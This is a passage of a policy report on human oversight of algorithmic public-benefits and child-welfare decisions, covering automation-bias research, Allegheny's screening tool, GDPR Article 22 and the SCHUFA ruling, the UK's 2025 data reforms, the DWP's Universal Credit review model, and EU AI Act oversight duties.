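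A fault then fed the model wrong information, in some cases replacing parts of a family's history with zeros. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those staff had seen. They used data on 11,802 calls from before and after the launch.

Staff used the tool but did not follow it blindly. After the launch, they investigated 71% of cases whose recalculated scores met the mandatory threshold, up from 58% of equivalent cases before. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. Social workers then visited these families and accepted more than half of those with underestimated scores for services, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that staff had recognised real problems.

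They were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the cases that should not have had the mandatory label, compared with 66% of all cases that had it.

These percentages are not values of d and f. The score is one input to the decision, and staff may have good reasons not to investigate a family with a correctly calculated high score, for example because it was investigated recently. The recalculated score is also a prediction, so it cannot show which children were in danger. Most displayed scores were equal or close to the recalculated ones, so staff rarely had to recognise a very large error.

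Field studies in policing and criminal justice are less encouraging. Green cites research in which London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign of a similar racial gap in how Allegheny staff followed their tool.

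### Why some reviewers do better

Independent information probably explains much of the Allegheny result. Staff had heard the call and could look up the family in the county's records, which still contained the history missing from the model's data. An official who sees only a score, or a summary produced by the same software, has nothing to compare it with.

Allegheny's staff had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later, who have always worked with a score, would do as well. Australia's aged-care assessors may face a similar problem, because if Parliament restores their override in several years, some of them will never have used one. Automation can also erode skills that people already have.

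How people treat algorithmic advice also depends on the task. Researchers have mostly found automation bias in aircraft cockpits, medical diagnosis and similar settings where a person could in principle find the right answer. Algorithm aversion is more common in forecasting, where even good predictions are often wrong. Eligibility decisions involve both kinds of task. Reviewers can check last month's earnings against payslips, but they can only estimate how much care an 85-year-old will need next year.

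Time pressure and complicated tasks may increase reliance on software. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) argues that productivity targets and approval from managers make it rational for staff to accept outputs without much thought. Spatola also reports experiments in which tools that gave direct answers led people to rely on them more over time. When the tools later gave wrong answers, these people missed even obvious errors.

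An experiment that lasts half an hour could easily miss changes that occur as people gain experience with an algorithm. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) therefore recommends ways to design trials and measure effects over repeated use.

None of these studies tested caseworkers who received advice from a language model. Such a model can draft a complete decision with reasons, which is closer to the direct answers in Spatola's experiments than to Allegheny's single number. The Allegheny result is therefore weak evidence that officials would catch a language model's mistakes.

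Incentives may explain some of the remaining differences. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment received about €4 to €6 on average, so ignoring good advice cost them little, whereas a hotline worker's mistake could leave a child in danger. In interviews after the experiment, professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

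Making reviewers answerable to others can reduce automation bias, according to research that De-Arteaga and colleagues discuss. However, it may push decisions in one direction. A judge may face criticism for releasing someone who commits another crime, but nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. This could help explain why judges so often overrode recommendations to release people. A benefits official whose manager checks only for overpayments has a similar reason to refuse doubtful claims.

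### Explanations, training and planted errors

The evidence that explanations help is weak, although they are a popular remedy. In the study by Selten and colleagues, some police officers received a short reason with each recommendation, for example, that robbers often flee by the highway. These reasons had no statistically significant effect on the officers' trust. In another experiment, on predictive policing, explanations that combined text and images increased retired officers' trust but did not improve their decisions.

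Explanations can also do harm. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, including one in which the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. Allegheny's tool gave no explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues think showing staff the model's inputs might have revealed the fault, but might also have discouraged them from checking the original records.

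Spatola points to a Stanford analysis which found that explanations can still help when checking them takes less effort than doing the task unaided and people have a good reason to check. A benefits system could meet the first condition by listing the payments it had added together, because an official could quickly compare them with the applicant's payslips. A list of several dozen weighted risk indicators would be much harder to check.

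Training can reduce some aspects of automation bias, but Green cites research in which the bias persisted after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the output. This is a problem for the EU AI Act, which requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*).

Asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the software's suggestion looks more promising, and Green cites studies in which this improved results. But officials must then judge every case themselves, which may use up much of the time the software was supposed to save.

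An agency could test its reviewers by planting cases with known mistakes among the real ones and counting how many of the mistakes they correct, which gives an estimate of d. It could estimate f by including cases where the result is known to be right. Spatola recommends testing whether people can still detect failures after repeated use, but none of these studies tested whether planted errors keep reviewers alert.

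Tests that plant errors for reviewers to catch need to be fairly large. If reviewers really catch 40% of errors, a test with 50 planted errors would usually give a result between 26% and 54%. Measuring f, the share of right results that reviewers spoil, takes even more cases because that share may be only 1% or 2%.

The tests must also not hurt anyone. The Allegheny fault accidentally created the kind of errors a tester might plant, but De-Arteaga and colleagues consider it unethical to do this deliberately with real families. A benefits agency could use fictitious applicants instead.

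### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Some policies restrict decisions that software makes alone, but an agency can get around this by adding an official who approves everything. Others let officials use discretion, although most research finds that people override algorithms badly. The strictest require "meaningful" oversight, but none defines the term.

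Green's larger objection is that these policies create a false sense of security. Politicians who doubt an algorithm's accuracy can approve it anyway, because a person will supposedly catch the mistakes. For example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, in sentencing, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have given the same sentence without the score. Green argues that a score has no purpose if it cannot change any sentence, and that if it can, the court should have examined whether it was good enough to do so.

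Green gives an example of shirked accountability from Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed poor investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The chief himself had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Because the chief and the vendors had chosen to use the system, Green holds them more responsible than the officers.

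Green does not conclude that software should decide alone. In the justification that agencies would have to submit for democratic review, they would first need to show that the algorithm is suitable. Some uses, such as facial recognition by police, would be banned outright. For the rest, the answer would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
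|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | Software makes most or all decisions | People decide, with software only where research shows a benefit |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | People decide, with software only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

Like Green, Walter (2023) wants proof that oversight works. Walter argues, in the context of the EU's AI Act, that agencies and companies should rely on human overseers only where evidence shows that they prevent harm in the case at hand. Walter cites an online experiment in which participants could not identify and improve incorrect recommendations.

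Allegheny is the main counterexample, and Green acknowledges that its staff overrode many errors. Human review can work, so it would be an overstatement to say that people in general cannot oversee algorithms. The case for testing still holds, because the county learned how well its staff coped only after a fault had produced wrong scores for real families. An agency could also check in advance for the conditions that seem to have helped, such as full access to the records.

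Allegheny shows a difficulty in proving that oversight works before deploying a tool. Staff may treat an invented call differently from a real report of child abuse, so the results of a laboratory test could be misleading. Requiring proof first could also delay a useful tool. After the launch, 21% of investigations led to new services for the family, up from 18%, although a before-and-after comparison cannot show that the tool caused the increase.

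Green's objection to unjust systems would still hold if reviewers were better. Even if the officials who checked Dutch childcare claims had judged every file correctly, the model that selected the files would still have used nationality. In such a case, good reviewers may even help an agency defend a system it should not be using.

A limited trial with real cases would be a reasonable compromise. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a US child protection trial that showed workers risk scores for only some households, chosen at random, to measure the effect on the workers' decisions and on the children. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (2026) describes a Swiss trial that began in January 2020. Each eligible case had an equal chance of receiving an algorithmic recommendation or the usual kind, and the placement officers never learned which it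 was.

The Swiss trial found that the algorithm improved refugees' employment. The officers did not know where a recommendation came from, so the trial is better evidence of the quality of the advice than of how officials treat advice they know comes from a machine. To test its reviewers, a benefits agency would need to compare decisions made by officials alone, by officials who see the software's result, and by the software alone. It could record the software's decisions without acting on them, then have independent experts decide the same cases without seeing any of the earlier decisions.

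## When a human's involvement counts under EU and UK data protection law

EU and UK data protection law applies special rules when a decision has serious consequences for someone and no human took a real part in it. This is a narrower test than whether a reviewer improves decisions, which experiments can measure. Agencies can avoid the rules by putting an official into the process, so courts and regulators have had to work out when the official's involvement counts.

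### Article 22 and the exception public bodies use

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU Court of Justice read the article as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, although the wording suggests that someone has to object first.

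The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. A benefits agency has no contract with its claimants, and people who need the money can hardly refuse consent freely, so public bodies mostly rely on legal authorisation.

A law that authorises automated decisions must contain safeguards. The CJEU held that people must at least be able to give their own view, challenge the decision and get a human to intervene. The agency must also use suitable statistical methods, correct inaccurate data and prevent discrimination. Lawmakers cannot use the exception to avoid the rest of the GDPR, such as the duty to collect no more data than necessary. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

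A refusal can therefore fall outside Article 22 if a caseworker properly considers it before it goes out. If a caseworker looks at it only after the applicant complains, the decision is still automated and the review is a safeguard.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The new text would list the conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also let companies rely on the contract exception even when a human could have made the decision. The proposal keeps the exception for decisions authorised by law, so it would change much less for benefits agencies than for lenders.

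### What makes an official's part real

The GDPR does not specify how much a human must do. EU regulators' 2018 guidelines require the person to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), suggests examining the person's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence.

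Suppose a caseworker must approve each refusal that software recommends. Authority means the caseworker may grant the benefit instead. Competence includes knowing what the software measures and where it tends to fail. Access to the data means seeing the payslips, not just the software's summary. A different result must also be a real possibility, which depends partly on time. A caseworker with 400 files to approve in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and would struggle to check a year's earnings even with full legal authority.

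Many of these conditions are outside the caseworker's control, so *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) addresses both the "designers" who set up human intervention and the "assessors" who carry it out.

The most detailed list comes from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) covers matters that a legal definition could easily miss:

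| Area | Examples from the checklist |
|---|---|
| Authority | The job description mentions overrides, and operators can halt the whole system without reprisal |
| Time | Each shift has a maximum workload, and operators do no other tasks while overseeing |
| Skills | The agency periodically tests how operators decide without the software |
| Attention | Operators change tasks, and testers insert false anomalies where this harms nobody |
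| Audit | Auditors sample decisions of different types, for example 10% of the total |

The power to halt the system would have been useful in Michigan, where the faults affected thousands of people at once. Testing operators without the software would help detect the loss of skill that worries researchers. The checklist also proposes tracking how often people override the system, although these rates alone are hard to interpret.

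For decisions with serious consequences, the EDPS suggests that more than one person check the result independently. If two reviewers each catch 40% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will catch 64%. Two officials who read the same misleading summary will probably miss many of the same errors, so the gain would be smaller.

The law firm DLA Piper considers the checklist useful well beyond EU institutions. But the EDPS designed it for self-assessment, not as a test of compliance, so an agency that meets every item on it has not shown that its decisions fall outside Article 22. The EDPS also warns that a system which needs frequent human intervention to work properly should not be used until its faults are fixed.

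### SCHUFA and the score that settled the loan

An agency may admit that software scores people automatically but argue that an official makes the decision later. The German credit-scoring company SCHUFA made a similar argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (the SCHUFA case).

A lender had refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method. It refused to reveal the factors and their weights, which it considered trade secrets, and said its customers made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint, and she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the legal question to the CJEU.

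The judges applied three conditions from Article 22. First, there must be a decision, which they held can include a calculated probability that someone will repay. Second, the decision must be based solely on automated processing, which nobody disputed for the score itself. Third, it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The Wiesbaden court had found that lenders relied strongly on the score and refused a loan in almost all cases where it was too low, so the judges held that producing the score was already an automated decision.

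The judges were concerned that counting only the lender's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, and the lender could not explain it because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Treating the score as mere preparation would also make Article 22 easy to circumvent.

As Verfassungsblog (2023) notes, the ruling relied on the German court's description of how lenders used the scores. The ruling does not specify how often someone must follow a score for their reliance on it to count as strong. Following it in "almost all cases" is clearly enough, but whether it is enough for officials to follow a score two times out of three could be disputed for years.

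### Applying SCHUFA to a benefits risk score

Many public systems assist officials without replacing them. Palmiotto (2024) argues in *When Is a Decision Automated?* that current legal definitions fail to capture this variety. For example, a benefits risk score often determines who gets checked rather than who gets paid.

A high score from the Dutch childcare model did not settle whether a parent was entitled to the benefit, but it did settle whether an official would review the application. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the legal result would then depend on what the review did to the parent:

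| What follows from a high score | Is the score itself likely to be an automated decision? |
|---|---|
| An official refuses the benefit in almost every case | Yes, because this closely resembles SCHUFA |
| Payments stop until an official has checked the claim | Probably, because losing income for weeks can be a significant effect |
| The claimant must send documents, but payments continue | Uncertain, and dependent on the burden and the penalty for not replying |
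| An official looks at the file first and drops weak cases before anything happens | Probably not, if that check is genuine |

One difference from SCHUFA helps the agencies. The lender in that case used a credit bureau's score and could not explain it, whereas an agency that runs its own model holds both the score and the file, so it can be made to explain both. The concern about circumvention still applies, because an agency could otherwise let a model stop people's payments and avoid Article 22 by having an official make the final decision a month later.

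If the score is a decision, a law must authorise the scoring. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law did so, because the law regulated the use of credit scores but not their production. A benefits statute that allows officials to check claims could have the same weakness if it does not provide for profiling every claimant with a model.

### What the agency has to explain

People subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU settled much of what that means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). According to the Advocate General, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her creditworthiness too low. The credit company, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, did not adequately explain the assessment or why it could not do so.

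The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, according to a passage quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. It does not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm, as Bird & Bird's *CJEU decision on algorithmic transparency and secret protection (CJEU C-203/22)* points out. A complicated formula would not be enough, because most people could not use it. The CJEU suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different.

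For a benefits score, such an explanation might be: "We selected your claim mainly because your reported rent rose by £300. If your rent had not changed, we would not have selected it." The claimant could then check whether the figure is right and send the new tenancy agreement. An outside expert looking for discrimination would still need the full list of indicators and weights.

A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. An Austrian rule that generally denied access when it would endanger a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR. An agency worried about helping fraudsters could make a similar case for withholding exact thresholds, but it would have more difficulty justifying a refusal to say which of the claimant's own details had mattered.

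If an official takes a real part in the decision, Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply, and the agency may no longer have to explain the software's logic under the GDPR. The applicant may then know less about a score that influenced the official than about one that decided the case alone. Other law can still require an explanation, including the duty to give reasons for official decisions and, for some systems, the EU AI Act.

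### The UK's move from prohibition to safeguards

The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. These have been in force since 5 February 2026.

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Allowed with safeguards |
| Decisions using sensitive data, such as health records | Explicit consent, or a law that serves a substantial public interest | Explicit consent, or a substantial public interest combined with a contract or legal authority |
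| Human role that takes a decision outside the rules | Developed by regulators and courts | "Meaningful human involvement", in the statute |
| Safeguards | Human intervention, a chance to comment and a right to challenge | The same, plus information about the decision |

A UK agency still needs a legal basis for its public task, but for most data it no longer needs a law that also authorises the automation. Parliament therefore has fewer occasions to debate a new system and write safeguards for it. The change matters less for disability and sickness benefits because claims usually contain health data, which the stricter rule still covers.

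The government argued that the old law was unclear and discouraged useful automation. In its *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, lists speed, consistency and fraud detection among the advantages of automation. It cites a Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) estimate that algorithms used to detect fraud in Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, could save £1.6 billion by 2030–31.

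Critics, including the legal charity Public Law Project, objected that the change weakens a protection people had by default. People now have to find out that software decided their case and then use their rights to contest it. In Michigan, most of the people accused never replied, which supports this objection. Critics also disliked Article 22D, which lets ministers make regulations on when human involvement counts as meaningful. A government that runs automated systems could use that power to exempt some of them from the safeguards, though Parliament would have to approve the regulations.

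The government's claim about clarity has some merit. The UK statute states that a decision without meaningful human involvement is automated, while EU law leaves this to interpretation. But the UK statute does not define "meaningful", so much still depends on the regulator.

### The ICO's draft test

The ICO's draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), updated on 31 March, gives five criteria for human involvement. The human should review the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, be able to influence the decision, and have the authority to change it. They should also understand the system's logic and limits, and consider the data behind the decision. The review must cover every person's case, so spot checks do not count, and the organisation should keep a record of what the human did.

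Under the draft, neither designing a system nor merely entering the data it uses to decide counts as human involvement in its decisions, though both are common claims. Australia's aged-care assessors would probably fail the test for their part in setting home-support levels, because they cannot change the result.

The definition of a decision is harder to apply. The ICO says a system makes a decision only if it evaluates or analyses personal information, not if it simply applies a rule that a human has already set. Its example is a business that programs its system to reject certain payment cards. A benefits system that refuses everyone with income above a fixed limit may look similar, but the refusal affects someone's livelihood. Another draft chapter, the ICO's *What is ADM?*, says a system can be covered even if it doesn't use AI or complex algorithms.

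Robodebt's software divided annual earnings by 26, which is a simple rule set in advance, but it also used the result to infer that a person had hidden income, which looks like an evaluation of that person. If the final guidance allowed agencies to classify this as merely applying a rule, the safeguards would not cover one of the most harmful kinds of automation.

The labels organisations give their systems may also be unreliable. In its impact assessment, the ICO observes that many organisations call their systems "decision support" and infers that fully automated decisions are rare. But SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* reports that the ICO's work on recruitment found many employers were probably relying on solely automated decisions. Public agencies may be mislabelling their systems too.

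The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* says final guidance was expected later in the year. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Until the guidance is final, the regulator's detailed view of the new law, which agencies already have, could still change.

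### Selecting Universal Credit claims for review

In November 2026 the DWP confirmed it was testing a machine-learning model to help choose Universal Credit claims for its Targeted Case Reviews, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. These reviews check whether people receive the right amount, and the department says they have already saved £1.7 billion. It also says its staff will always make the decisions on selected cases.

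Automated selection was in use before the trial. *'There will always be a human intervention'*, a discussion on the welfare rights site rightsnet, quotes an account of a risk-based system that assessed all claims more than six months old and suggested which to review. The DWP released an impact assessment whose section on automation contained little beyond the promise that there will always be a human intervention.

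That promise concerns the claimant's entitlement. Whether selecting a claim is also an automated decision depends on what happens before staff reach a conclusion. Under the ICO's draft, a human must step in before the decision affects the person. If the model selects a claim and the department demands documents before any official has considered the choice, an official's judgement afterwards is too late to count as involvement in the selection. If an official first reads the file and can drop the case, the selection may not be solely automated.

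Selection for a review also has to have a significant effect. The DWP's best argument is that a review alone takes nothing away, since anyone on a benefit may have to prove they qualify. The department takes a similar view of the information that banks will supply under new anti-fraud powers, saying in *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* that a flag on an account does not indicate wrongdoing.

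For claimants, however, a review can have serious consequences. They have 14 days to provide evidence, sometimes including documents that are years old, and may lose the benefit if they do not, according to Polish Express' *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP*. *Targeted Case Reviews* (Tomlinson, Kasoulide and colleagues, 2023) explains that failing to respond is enough for a referral on suspicion of fraud. In Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026), a disabled woman said that repeated reviews had destroyed her life and that the department knew about her history of suicidal thoughts. Her experience does not show how most people fare, but the ICO's draft says that a decision with little effect on most people can still be significant for someone at risk.

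Under the draft, organisations that cannot confidently identify who will suffer significant effects should also apply the safeguards to everyone. The DWP reviews very large numbers of claims and cannot know in advance how each person will cope, so the draft's reasoning strongly supports treating selection as a significant decision. SCHUFA gives weaker support, because only about 21% of reviews find a payment error, so selection is far from settling the outcome. The judgment also does not bind UK courts, though they may take it into account.

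The 21% figure is also relevant to the case for the model. At one million reviews a year, roughly the current scale, about 790,000 would find no error. If better selection raised the success rate to 30%, the department could find the same number of errors with 700,000 reviews and spare 300,000 people a review. A trial should establish whether the new model can do this, preferably by comparing its selections with a random sample.

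The department's earlier model for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments to new claimants, gives reason for caution. An internal analysis in February 2024 found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The Public Law Project obtained the analysis through a freedom of information request. The disparities need an explanation, but they do not prove discrimination, because error rates may also differ between groups.

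The financial benefit was also small. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that staff rejected about 7,000 advance requests that the model had flagged, which directly saved less than £5 million over three years. Judging how strongly staff relied on the model would also require the number of flagged requests they approved.

*Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out* reported that the department stopped routinely pausing flagged claims during investigations after claimants and elected representatives complained. Continuing to pay people during a review makes being flagged less harmful, whether or not a court would call the flag a decision.

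If selection counts, the DWP can still use the model, but it must tell claimants about the decision, let them comment on and contest it, and provide a human who can intervene. The department says some of the model's criteria must stay confidential to protect the benefits system. It could withhold the exact weights and still tell a claimant that a change in reported savings had prompted the review. The research group Administrative Fairness Lab wants better explanations of this kind and a limit of one review per person a year. The right to human intervention could also help someone who has just passed a review, because an official could cancel the next one before the 14 days begin.

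## The EU AI Act's oversight rules for public benefits systems

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, whether they decide alone or only advise an official. The Act regulates the software itself, much as product safety law regulates a machine. An agency therefore cannot avoid the Act by giving an official a real part in a decision, though doing so can keep the decision outside the GDPR's rules on automation. The Act's main requirements start to apply to benefits systems on 2 December 2027.

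### How a benefits system becomes high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Point 5(a) covers AI systems that evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public assistance benefits and services, and systems that grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It applies to public authorities and to companies working on their behalf. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count unemployment and sickness benefits, long-term care, social housing and childcare among these services. Evaluating eligibility includes working out how much someone should receive. Tax remission falls outside point 5(a) because it is not a benefit or service as such, even if it helps the same people.

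Whether a system is classed as high-risk depends on the purpose its provider states in the instructions, sales material and technical documents, and an official's involvement does not change that purpose. The European Commission treats software that flags possible fraud as high-risk even if a case handler investigates every flag, because a flag can lead to extra scrutiny, delay or suspension. A model like the one the DWP is testing on Universal Credit would be high-risk in the EU, whether or not its selections count as automated decisions under data protection law.

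Article 6(3) exempts a system that only performs a narrow procedural task, prepares for an assessment, improves work a person has already finished, or detects patterns in past decisions without replacing them. Providers judge for themselves whether they qualify. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives examples on both sides of the line:

| High-risk | Exempt |
|---|---|
| A chatbot that answers a caseworker's legal questions about a particular application | A chatbot that looks up facts for the caseworker, such as the applicant's age |
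| Software that recommends whether to pay unemployment benefit | Software that translates applications |
| Software that ranks applicants for social housing | Software that summarises medical reports, if the caseworker also reviews the relevant information in them |

The medical reports example is the least convincing, because a summary that leaves out a recent fall could change the result. A caseworker who reads the reports carefully will notice the omission but save little time, while one who trusts the summary has no reason to check the reports. The Commission's own draft warns that a provider cannot escape the high-risk rules simply by requiring human involvement, yet this exemption depends heavily on that involvement.

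A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, finances or reliability. Predicting which applicants will make a false claim is profiling, but sorting them by age may not be. This rule excludes most software that scores individual claimants from the exemption, even if the score plays only a small part in the decision.

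The limit can also affect software that checks officials. An agency may use an exempt system to look for inconsistencies in past eligibility decisions. If the system also evaluated individual caseworkers, for example to find those who approve every application, it would probably be profiling them.

A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The Commission proposed dropping this registration in November 2025, but Parliament and the Council kept it in a simpler form, according to the law firm Cooley. Journalists and claimants' groups will therefore be able to see which systems providers have exempted. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the CJEU can settle what the Act means. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end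 of 2026.

### Whether fixed-rule software counts as AI

These rules apply only if the software is an AI system. The Act's definition, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires a machine-based system with some degree of autonomy that uses its input to infer how to produce a result, such as a decision, a recommendation or a prediction. The system may adapt after deployment but does not have to.

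Inference is the difficult part of the definition. Systems that automatically carry out rules written solely by people fall outside it, according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on the definition of AI systems*. Logic-based systems also rely on predefined rules, but they can count as AI if they infer from encoded knowledge, according to Reed Smith's *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system*. The distinction seems to be between software that derives conclusions from its rules and software that only carries out steps someone wrote down. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) also exclude very simple predictions, such as forecasting a price from its historical average.

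The Act does not govern Australia or Michigan, and the Dutch office stopped using nationality years before the Act existed, but the four systems are a useful test of the definition:

| System | Would it be an AI system under the Act? |
|---|---|
| Robodebt | Probably not. It divided, compared and sent letters according to rules that people had written |
| MiDAS | Probably not, though its logic trees make this less certain |
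| Dutch childcare risk model | Very probably, because it learned from past applications |
| Australian home-care tool | Uncertain. People wrote some of its rules, but it also uses weights estimated from data |

Robodebt's income averaging closely resembles the simple predictions that the Commission excludes.

The home-care tool is harder to classify because it uses regression equations. Reed Smith reports that the guidelines exclude systems that speed up traditional methods such as linear or logistic regression, because they do not go beyond basic data processing. An agency could argue that this exclusion covers any regression model, but the example CMS gives is a satellite telecommunication system, which is a very different use from deciding how much care a person receives. Many machine-learning systems also estimate weights from past cases, as regression does.

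A broad reading of the exclusion could exempt even a model that discriminated by nationality, because engineers often use logistic regression to build scorecards like the Dutch one. If software like the home-care tool counts as AI, it is high-risk, because the Commission lists allocating home-care hours as an example of a high-risk use.

Fixed rules are easier to check, which is an argument for regulating them more lightly, but this did little for Robodebt's victims because the public did not have the rule. The AI Act's duties to design for oversight and train overseers would not cover a Robodebt-style system in the EU, but Article 22 of the GDPR would, because it applies whether or not the software is AI.

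### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

Overseers must understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and unexpected results. For a fraud model, this should include knowing how often its flags are right and whether that differs between groups. Someone who sees only individual files cannot find this out, so at least one overseer needs figures for all the claims the system has scored.

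The people overseeing the system must remain aware of automation bias, especially when a person makes decisions using the system's information or recommendations. They must also interpret the output correctly. A caseworker might take a risk score of 0.8 to mean an 80% chance of fraud, when it may only mean that the claim looks more like past incorrect claims than most others do. The Dutch officials who reviewed high-scoring applications could not see which indicators had produced the score, so they had little basis for interpreting it.

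Under the Act, overseers must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. Australia's aged-care assessors have no such power over home-support levels. If the Act applied there, the department would struggle to defend a rule that bound everyone to the tool's result. But it could give the power to override results to a few senior officials instead of the assessors.

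Finally, overseers must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". A benefits system that simply stopped could leave people without rent money, so a safer arrangement would continue existing payments, hold back new debt notices and send new applications to officials.

Article 14 does not require anyone to review each case. It allows the overseer to be what Baum and Laux call a "switch", who can stop the system, rather than a "gate", who must approve each decision. The Act requires two people to confirm a result separately only for remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, with some exceptions. A benefits agency could therefore comply with Article 14 while its software refuses claims that no official has read, although the GDPR might still prohibit this.

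Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight include causal power and knowledge, which the abilities listed in Article 14 cover fairly well. The list covers self-control less well, mainly through awareness of automation bias, and doesn't address whether the overseer wants to prevent harm. A caseworker with a target for closing files could have every listed ability and still approve every file.

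### What the provider builds and what the agency does

The Act divides oversight duties between the provider and the deployer. The agency's duties as deployer are mostly in Article 26, which the European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out in full.

| | Provider, often a vendor | Deployer, the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | Builds the function | Gives someone the authority to use it |
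| Knowledge | Explains the system's limits and how to read its output | Assigns competent, trained people and supports them |
| Data | Chooses and checks the training data | Makes sure the data it controls are relevant and representative |
| Faults | Corrects the system | Monitors it, reports risks and suspends use if necessary |
| Records | Builds in automatic logging | Keeps the logs for at least six months |

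An agency that develops its own system, as the Dutch benefits office did, has the duties of both provider and deployer. An agency can also become a provider by accident. *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (Data Protection Report, 2026) explains that an agency that starts using a general-purpose chatbot to assess claims has changed the system's purpose to a high-risk one and takes on the provider's obligations. This could surprise an office whose staff have started pasting applications into a tool bought for drafting letters.

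The Act requires agencies to keep logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is short for benefits, because disputes such as those over Robodebt can involve payments from years earlier. An agency should therefore probably keep the logs at least until people can no longer appeal.

An agency must also report serious incidents immediately. These include breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, so an agency that discovered its model was unlawfully discriminating would have to tell the provider and the authorities even if nobody had complained.

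The Act sets no maximum caseload. It requires "necessary support" for overseers, which could include time, but leaves agencies free to organise their own staff. If a provider's instructions said that a proper review takes ten minutes, an agency that allowed 72 seconds would have trouble showing that it had followed them. A claimant would find it much harder to challenge such a short review if the instructions gave no time.

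The 2026 amendments also weakened a general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy", but they must take measures to support it. The stricter duty in Article 26 still covers the staff an agency assigns to oversight, so the change matters more for colleagues who only use the system's results.

### Who answers for a biased overseer

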